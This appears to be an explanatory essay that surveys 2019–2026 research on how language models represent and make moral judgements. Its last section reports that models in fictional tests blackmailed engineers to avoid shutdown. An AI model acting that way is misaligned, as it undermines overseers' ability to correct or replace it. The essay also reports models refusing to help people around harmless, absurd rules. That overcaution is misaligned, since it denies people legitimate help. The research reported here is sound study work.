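Someone describing a family quarrel to a chatbot might mention the restaurant, the rain and the price of the wine before the secret she had promised to keep. A good adviser notices that the promise matters morally. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this ability moral sensitivity in *Beyond Verdicts*. An adviser without it may reason carefully about the wrong details.

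### From predicting words to judging cases

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the weights, as in Churchland's face network, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong", although nobody has labelled the case for it. People have written a great deal about thieves, sick children and desperate parents, usually with some sign of blame or sympathy, and a network predicts those signs better if its weights encode which details go with them.

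A model trained only to predict text will continue any text, cruel or kind, so developers train it again on preferred answers. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. The people who choose and the company that instructs them therefore influence what the model treats as right.

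An early system, the Moral Choice Machine of 2019, relied on text alone. As TU Darmstadt's *The Moral Choice Machine* explains, it took a question such as "Should I kill time?" and scored two replies, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". It turned sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. It then subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes" and averaged the result over several ways of asking. By this measure it was fine to kill time but not living beings, and good to help people but not to help a thief. The verdicts changed when the researchers used news and books from different periods between 1510 and 2009, so they reflected the morals of the machine's sources.

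Delphi, from 2021, learned from millions of explicit moral judgements by Americans, according to Nautilus. Raters marked 92.1% of its answers as correct, against 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. Small changes of wording could still reverse its answers. In its answers, becoming a robot was bad but becoming a cyborg was acceptable, and it was acceptable to tell a Christian, but not a Muslim, that God does not exist. Albrecht and two colleagues studied models with "superhuman" scores on ethics tests in a 2022 paper, cited in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). Albrecht's team reversed the models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

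Some newer models handle clear cases very well. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 chose the moral one of two actions in 98.8% of a standard set of short stories. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 74.8% and Qwen2.5-72B in 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. All three scored between 50% and 57% when rating everyday situations on a five-point scale.

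### Moral categories inside a model

Guarini looked for moral structure in the activation space of 24 hidden units, and researchers can search the much wider layers of a language model in a similar way.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each category, and as many again about breaches of mere social convention. They ran these through 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and recorded the point that each layer reached at the last token. For each category they then calculated a direction:

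v = (average point of the category's scenarios) − (average point of the comparison scenarios)

Suppose a layer had only two dimensions, and the care scenarios averaged (3, 2) while the comparison scenarios averaged (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 for care along this direction, and one at (1.2, 4) scores 1.2. The average of the care scenarios resembles one of Churchland's prototypes, but the researchers calculated it, and the model does not necessarily compare anything with it.

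Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled. In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions separated the posts in its category from others, though sometimes only slightly. For every direction, a matching post outscored a comparison post at least 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Later training altered categories that were already present. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and made all five categories less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

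Earlier work in the same series as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that moral content becomes readable early in a model's training and in nearly every layer. But the 2026 paper calls merely detecting that a text involves morality "a low bar". A model might also hold moral information that has no effect on its answers.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the models' answers by using a technique called steering. While a model is running, steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the point h that the model has reached, so that h becomes h + αv. In the two-dimensional example, setting α to 1 would move the new text from (2.5, 4) to (3.5, 4), further towards care. The models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values moved roughly in proportion to α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, so the directions evidently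 do affect answers. But steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, so a direction for "authority", say, may represent more than one idea. Answering a questionnaire about general values is also quite different from judging a particular act.

To study such verdicts, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others concerned prudence (such as skipping a safety check), manners (such as interrupting a speaker), taste or evidence. A third group described good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

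They then ran both versions of a pair through a model and copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to later ones. If copying its output shifts the verdict, the verdict depends on something the head carries. The researchers tried this on 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In every model, the heads that shifted moral verdicts also shifted verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral and other cases when the prompt contained the word "morally", and for a slightly smaller share in moral cases when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used set of test cases, removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between a model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable acts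 by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

These models therefore seem to judge a theft and a rude remark using mostly the same internal mechanisms. They can still tell the two apart. When the researchers asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the human raters' category 81% to 92% of the time. But removing or swapping the direction that represented the category "moral" usually weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. Many of the finer internal features that seemed to detect morality mostly responded to the word "morally".

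This fits the results of Yu and colleagues if recognising what kind of question a case raises is largely separate from answering it. It fits less well with the idea that models have a special region for moral cases, like the one Churchland conjectures in the brain, if that region is supposed to produce the verdicts. The models may resemble people in this respect, since psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgement is a separate ability or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct. Sharing components between moral and other judgements doesn't make the verdicts worse, but it does mean that a researcher who finds a "moral" component should check how it responds to bad manners.

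### Finding the promise among the details

Most tests of moral judgement make the relevant facts hard to miss. The writer uses words like "steal" and "betray", leaves out irrelevant details and ends by asking for a verdict. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral abilities between 2020 and 2025, and found only one that required a model to pick out the moral details from unfiltered information. A third of the papers tested moral sensitivity in some way, often indirectly. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

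Kilov and colleagues tried to test moral sensitivity directly. They gave 12 published cases to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each model had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and 590 assessors then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at picking out the relevant features.

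For a second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers and used 586 assessors. This time, three of the models did worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features.

The researchers gave each system a score, β, relative to the lay answers. The statistical model they used turns this into a probability of winning a comparison:

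p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the new cases, so an assessor would prefer its list of features to a lay person's about 41% of the time. The table gives the corresponding percentage for each of the other systems whose difference from lay people was statistically significant.

| System | Preferred to lay answer, published cases | Preferred to lay answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
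| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini were also worse than lay people at weighting the features in the new cases. No system differed clearly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. So the models' weakness was in noticing what mattered, the step that most tests leave out.

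The differences are modest, though, and the lay answers were a fairly high standard because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. The new cases were also noisier than the old ones and could not have been in the models' training data, so either difference could explain the drop.

The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the tasks. Training in moral philosophy may not help people notice what matters in an everyday story, or it may help in ways that the assessors, who were also lay people, did not reward. The second possibility would also weaken the results for the models, since a fluent style might have won or lost them some comparisons.

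### Ignoring the foul smell

A morally sensitive adviser should also ignore facts that don't matter morally. People often fail to do this. In experiments, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics have questioned such findings.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for something similar in language models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, each pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and placed them before unrelated moral questions. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The text experiments used Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and the much larger GPT-4.1.

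Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In these clear cases, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to the right action fell by an average of 30 percentage points after an unpleasant story. Much of that drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in any of the models. The story's mood mattered much more in another test, where models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of calling an act wrong by 53 points compared with neutral stories. On longer dilemmas from Reddit, the models' answers also shifted, but not in a consistent direction.

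Neither telling the models to ignore irrelevant context nor letting Qwen3-4B reason before it answered reliably helped. In one case, its reasoning included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood because of a messy roommate. That is a sensible basis for guessing what someone would do next, which is what text prediction rewards, but the question was what the person should do.

Three of the four models were very small, and GPT-4.1 consistently shifted less. In July 2026, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2025 experiments, reported a test of eight newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. The team had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 moral cases and added three kinds of noise: Shaw's stories, irrelevant details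 and unrelated chat histories. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case with and without the noise.

The researchers used a program to measure whether the two lists meant the same thing. They did not ask anyone to judge whether the lists were good. The program turns each feature into an embedding of 4,096 numbers and compares embeddings by the angle between them, so that features with the same meaning score close to 1. It matches each feature in one list with the closest feature in the other, then averages the scores. Lists from unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists from the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did much worse and sometimes scored no higher than unrelated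 cases, so the measure can detect failure.

This is encouraging, but a model can get a high average and still miss something important. Suppose it lists six features of a clean case, and five reappear word for word in its list for the noisy version. The sixth, a broken promise that decides the case, is missing, and its closest match scores only 0.6. The average is then 5.6 ÷ 6, or about 0.93, which is higher than any of the eight models achieved. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score perfectly by giving the same bland list every time.

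The newer test doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong, because the 2025 experiments measured whether assessors found a list convincing, while Shaw's measured changes in verdicts. The newer models may well be more sensitive, particularly as they had time to reason, but a model can list the same features twice and still weigh them differently each time.

### Feelings that might matter

It is harder to judge whether an emotion is irrelevant when it belongs to the person in the story. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of contested acts, like buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated each act from 1 to 7.

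The models generally rated acts as more acceptable when a positive emotion was added, and often as less acceptable when a negative one was. Qwen-3-8B's ratings changed most, rising by 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell slightly in both cases. The researchers also used pairs of claims in which one was clearly reasonable and the other was not. For example, a woman may expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. With a negative emotion added, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, and GPT-5.1 did so in 3%.

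Four people rated 100 of the contested acts in the same way. On average, positive emotions raised their ratings by 0.20 and negative ones by 0.25. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic pattern. That is true of these four, but four people are too few to show what humans in general do. The four raters' average shifts were also about as large as those of GPT-5.1, and one person's ratings rose by 0.85 when the emotion was negative.

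It is also debatable whether the emotions should have had no effect. Remorse made acts more acceptable to the models, and many people would also think better of someone who regrets what he is doing. A judge who ignored remorse entirely would give very stable verdicts but might miss something morally relevant.

### Changes that ought to make a difference

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed facts that usually matter to people. Each of their dilemmas set a moral rule against a benefit of breaking it. For example, the only way to save a gang's hostages might be to kill its leader. One variation spelled out the benefit, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third turned strangers into family or friends.

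Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by between 5 and 15 percentage points. So did 132 people surveyed about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were family or friends (about 12 points), followed by when the suffering was vivid (about 10) and when there was an explicit benefit (about 8). Most models shifted most in response to the explicit benefit, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers in the same cases as they did.

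Whether models should copy the weight people give to family ties is itself a moral question. Some philosophers think a person may do more for her own child than for a stranger's, while others consider this a bias. Sauter and Schirmer found that engineers can adjust this weight, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the model's internal state for an original dilemma from its state for the varied version, and used the average difference to steer the model. Steering in one direction removed the effect of family ties and steering in the other strengthened it, while scores on tests of other abilities fell by one to three points. The builder of an AI adviser could therefore decide how much family should count without users knowing.

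### How the story and the question are put

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 first-person accounts of conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a separate model rewrite the accounts without changing the underlying conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

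Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were given identical text again. Changing the narrative voice and removing the forum's usual phrases altered 24.3%. In one account, a man questions his girlfriend's wish for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. He ends by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The facts about the tea were the same, but the new ending revealed something about his attitude, and human readers might have reacted to it too. The study didn't test people in the same way, so it can't show whether their verdicts would have been steadier.

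How the researchers asked the question mattered at least as much. Asking for an explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original accounts. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Models that reason at length before answering were only slightly steadier, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed between such set-ups.

The largest change came when the researchers presented the account without instructions. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to name who was at fault, but in only 9.2% when they had no instructions. Their answers without instructions mostly offered support and practical advice, and about a fifth gave no verdict. A language model sorted these answers into verdicts, which adds some error, but human checkers agreed with each other 89% of the time on whether an answer implicated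 the narrator. Someone who just tells one of these models her story is therefore asking in the way least likely to get her blamed.

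## Whether language models reason morally or imitate reasoning

A chatbot that notices a broken promise in a family quarrel and calls it serious may have worked out why the promise matters, or it may be repeating what people usually write after a story like that. The user gets the same advice either way, so the advice alone can't show which happened.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, addressed this problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. Its central distinction, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, is between moral performance and moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua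 May, a philosopher at the university and one of the paper's authors, says, "You can perform well but not understand."

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to Chomsky, whose linguistics also inspired Mikhail's moral grammar. For Chomsky, competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance is her use of it. People usually infer competence from good performance, because a person who judges a wide range of cases well probably understands them. The inference is weaker for a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of discussions of the same cases.

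The distinction matters in practice. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve can answer seven times eight but not thirteen times seventeen. Haas and colleagues similarly argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well across very many cases. They describe three difficulties in testing for competence.

The first problem Haas and colleagues raise is imitation, which they call the facsimile problem. Psychologists designed most moral test questions for people, and the questions are now in the training data along with experts' comments on them. When Schröder and colleagues reworded familiar scenarios, the models' ratings moved away from people's, as one would expect if the models had relied partly on familiar wording. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions designed to detect when a model is predicting what people want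 to hear.

One proposed test uses a case of artificial insemination in which a father is also his child's half-brother. This could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife, because the son and the child would then have the same biological father. The case resembles incest, so a system that judged by similarity to familiar cases might condemn it. But nobody has sex with a relative, and the donor and the mother are not related by blood, so the usual genetic worry does not apply. A good answer would discuss other things, such as whether anyone felt pressed to agree and what the family will tell the child. A warning about inbreeding would show that the model was relying on the resemblance to incest. The test works only until it is published, because developers can then train models on it.

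The second difficulty is the number of considerations that can bear on a case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues propose taking one scenario and systematically varying such details, the wording and the format. They cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Two reasons for the lie, two days and two formats give eight versions of the question, and a competent model's verdict should depend only on the reason. The distractor tests of Kilov and colleagues make some of these checks.

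The third difficulty is moral pluralism, which the sources describe differently. According to UAB Reporter, morality varies across cultures and areas of life, a problem no clever test can solve, so the world may need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. This variation makes it hard to say what the right answer is. Freire and colleagues describe a problem inside the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them. It is then hard to say which answer is the model's own.

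May does not think any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. His standard is demanding but reasonable. We can't observe a person's reasons producing her verdict either, so we judge by whether her verdicts change when the reasons change and stay the same when they don't. A model that kept passing such tests on new cases would provide similar evidence.

### Grading the reasoning

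Most tests of moral performance assess only the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues argue for testing the quality of the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious attempt so far, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about 59% of them the model advises a person, for example someone whose friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care. In the rest the model must act itself, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

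The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and a second expert reviewed them. Of the 23,018 criteria in the full set, about 39% concern identifying what is relevant and 24% concern weighing considerations against one another. The rest concern clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something critically important.

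A perfect answer meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and scores 100. The score can be thought of as

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

where all the weights count as positive numbers. Suppose that there were only four criteria for the unappealing meal. An answer should consider the friend's feelings (+3), mention honesty (+2) and suggest something to say (+1), and it should not recommend mocking the food (−2). An answer that does all of this except mention honesty scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 8 = 75.

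Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check its decisions, two experts graded answers from three models, and they agreed well with each other. GPT-oss-120b's F1 score, which falls when it misses a criterion or wrongly credits one, was 76% in its worst category. GPT-5 did only slightly better as a judge and cost 80 times as much.

Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm and 48% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, which does not match its results table.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed to identify that relying on an AI chess tutor could stunt pupils' independent thinking and so hurt them in their next tournament. Scores were almost unrelated to a model's performance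 in mathematics or programming. Models scored about 65% when told to follow Kant or Bentham, 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement.

These results look poor, but some of the differences between models may have little to do with moral reasoning. Within most families of models, a small or medium-sized version beat the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models have to spell out their steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Companies with closed models also tend to release only a summary of the reasoning, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27% for weighing considerations may partly reflect what Google lets people see.

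### Giving models the experts' task

In the original study, experts listed everything a good analysis should contain, while models wrote analyses and lost marks for whatever they left out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave seven models the experts' task for 100 of the dilemmas. The judge from the original study then decided how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's list.

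| Model | Share of experts' points in its own list | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

All seven models did much better at listing than at answering an open question. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models contain most of the experts' knowledge about these cases, but that an open question doesn't elicit it.

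That is plausible for the three large models, but the small models' results make it harder to say what the lists measure. Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model by 2026 standards, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have enough moral knowledge and lack only the ability to organise it. But a long list of considerations that matter in nearly every dilemma, such as honesty, consent, the people affected and the long-term results, would also cover many of an expert's points. Researchers could test this by scoring a model's list for one dilemma against the experts' criteria for a different one. If the score were still about 70%, much of the original match would come from generic points.

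Even without that control, the open answers separate strong models from weak ones far better than the lists do, with 18 points between the best and worst answers compared with 8 for the lists. The open answers are also closer to what someone seeking advice would get, since she needs the few considerations that decide her case, in a sensible order.

Zhu and Lazar also blame the experts' criteria for some of the low scores. Chiu and colleagues had told the experts that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to review 11,450 criteria, and it classified 44% as too narrow. It rewrote those in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the new versions. The average score of 13 models then rose from 71% to 89%, and even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, reached 89%.

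Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, for instance because they combined two demands in one criterion. But general criteria are easier to meet, so scores were almost certain to rise. The experts were also told to make each criterion specific to its dilemma, which conflicts with making it general. "Considers that the friend may take a refusal as a rejection" is narrower than "considers the friend's feelings", and an answer that meets it shows more attention to the case. Rewriting criteria like this removes some arbitrary demands and some useful ones, and the higher scores don't show how many of each.

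The models' lists also contained points that the experts had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models' lists with the experts' on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the experts' lists had the most to add. Across all the comparisons, they counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only an expert made. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models and experts were nearly equal on consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar admit that some philosophers would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

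Language models did nearly all the grading in this reanalysis. GPT-oss-120b judged the lists, although the experts had checked its grading only on open answers. GPT-5.4 wrote some of the lists, helped decide which points were new, and rewrote the criteria. Models trained on similar text may grade each other's phrasing as clear and complete when a philosopher would judge it too vague. Having people grade a few hundred lists would show how serious this problem is.

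In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar objects that nobody knows what a score of 70% means, because no human did the models' task. The original study contains something close to a human comparison, though. To check that their criteria did not favour one side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues had experts write careful reasoning of about 500 words on 30 cases. Reasoning for one conclusion scored 0.53 on average, and reasoning for the other scored 0.55. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the experts did worse than the large models. The cases were few and models often write at greater length, so this is weak evidence for Lazar's suspicion that 70% is not a bad mark.

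Zhu and Lazar caution that their result concerns tidy, written dilemmas and does not settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Lofty reasons

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that language models imitate moral reasoning. They used the six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug that he can't afford for his dying wife. A child at stage 1 might say that Heinz would go to prison. Someone at stage 4 might say that the law forbids theft, and someone at stage 5 or 6 that a right to life matters more than property. Most adults reason at about stage 4.

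Kasat and colleagues gave 13 language models Heinz's dilemma and five others, then had language models assign each of more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The scoring models placed 86% of the answers at stages 5 and 6, where only about 20% of people's answers fall. Asking a model to think step by step, or to play a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that produces it in people.

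Kasat and colleagues may be right that language models imitate moral reasoning, but the models' high stages of moral development are poor evidence for it. A machine that could reason about morality would not need to develop through the earlier stages as a child does, and a person who learned about ethics from books would also talk about rights and principles. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because developers train models towards the kind of language that defines the highest stages. No human checked the stages that the automated judges assigned.

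They also found that a model's stage hardly varied between dilemmas, and say that a system that gives identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about them. But only the stage stayed nearly the same. Someone could appeal to rights in both the Heinz case and a case about a broken promise and still say quite different things about each.

The comparison of reasons with choices is more relevant, because a model whose stated reasons have nothing to do with its choices is imitating reasoning in the plainest sense. Overall, the two were clearly linked, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). In some models, such as GPT-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, high-stage arguments often accompanied choices that the researchers thought typical of stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both trained to reason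 at length.

A choice may not have a stage, however, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons. A person can refuse to steal the drug out of fear or out of respect for a principle that protects everyone. If a model's answer argues from universal rights and then recommends that Heinz obey the law, it may be inconsistent, or the recommendation may rest on the premise that the law protects those rights.

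Other research has more directly compared the reasons models give with what caused their answers. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, in which models gave fluent explanations that left out the features that had driven their answers. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Haidt's interviews suggest that people also invent reasons after the fact, so the problem is not unique to models, but nobody should treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its verdict.

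### Acting on the same view twice

A better way to test whether a reason matters to a model is to change the reason and watch what the model does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) did this with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an AI agent in three situations and had to either act or do nothing. In one, a chemical leak was getting worse, but the agent's instructions were to wait for legal review. In another, the agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already turned it down. In the third, a customer wanted a direct answer about how a financial company used personal data, but the agent's instructions favoured sending a link.

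The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation and raised the stakes in five steps, for example by increasing the price of the upgrade from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each combination 100 times. They took no view about which choice was right in these dilemmas, and measured four other things:

- *Stability* is high if paraphrases do not change how often the model acts.
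- *Monotonicity* is high if rising stakes push the model steadily in one direction. It is the net change in how often the model acts, divided by all the movement up and down, with a correction for chance. If the rate goes from 20% to 50%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the net change is 70 points and the total movement is 90, which gives 0.78 before the correction.
- *Decisiveness* is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rate of acting at each level of stakes. It is 1 if the model always does the same thing and 0 if it acts half the time.
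- *Pareto viability* comes from extra versions in which everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it. It is 1 if the model always takes that option and 0 if it does so half the time.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers, so one low number lowers it sharply. A model with 0.9 for stability, 1 for monotonicity, 0.1 for decisiveness and 0.9 for Pareto viability scores only 0.53.

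No model did well in all three situations. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one situation did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question. Paraphrasing alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by as much as 99 percentage points at one level of stakes, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points at least once.

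Still, the models usually responded sensibly to rising stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it was cheap and in 2% when it would take half the pension. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and situation scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. The models therefore responded to a morally important fact, which straightforward imitation would not predict. But wording that should not matter could still override this response, so the results don't fit settled moral views either.

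Libert and colleagues conclude that no tested model has a coherent enough policy for anyone to align it with human values. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three situations, each with a single forced choice. They also did not test people, who might change their minds more than they expect. Low decisiveness could also reflect uncertainty rather than incoherence, since the researchers regard both options as defensible. But an unsure agent can say so and still treat similar customers alike, and six of the nine models scored below 0.20 for decisiveness on the data question.

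A model could be coherent without being good, since the network trained on the slave-owning citizens' judgements could easily pass the first three tests. But incoherence is a reason to doubt that a model's stated principles guide what it does.

Lazar thinks that language models' main weakness is now coherence. He regards reasoning about a single written case as solved or solvable, and distinguishes knowing what the reasons support from being disposed to act on them. In a study he describes, his team made 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one before. For example, saving ten people is better than saving one, so a model should also choose it more often over an unrelated option, such as protecting a forest. When asked directly, the models ranked the steps correctly about 97% of the time. When the researchers compared each step with unrelated options, the best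 models scored only 70% to 80% for keeping to the same order. GLM 4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, scored 10%.

Another study by Lazar's team tested whether models would help people get around a rule. Some rules were legitimate, while others were unjust or absurd, and helping people get around those would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, and Grok mostly helped in all of them. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing between the two kinds of rule. Lazar blames the way companies train their models rather than an inability to tell the rules apart.

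### Learning from reasons and from cases

If training is the cause, different training might help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to a summary of the research, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training a model on good responses to similar dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included the ethical deliberation behind them, the rate fell to 3%.

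This is some of the best evidence that a model's moral reasoning is connected to what it does. If there were no connection, adding the reasons to the training text should have made little difference. It does not prove that the model understood the reasons, because the deliberation also added text about the kind of character the AI should have, and the model may have picked up that character without following the arguments.

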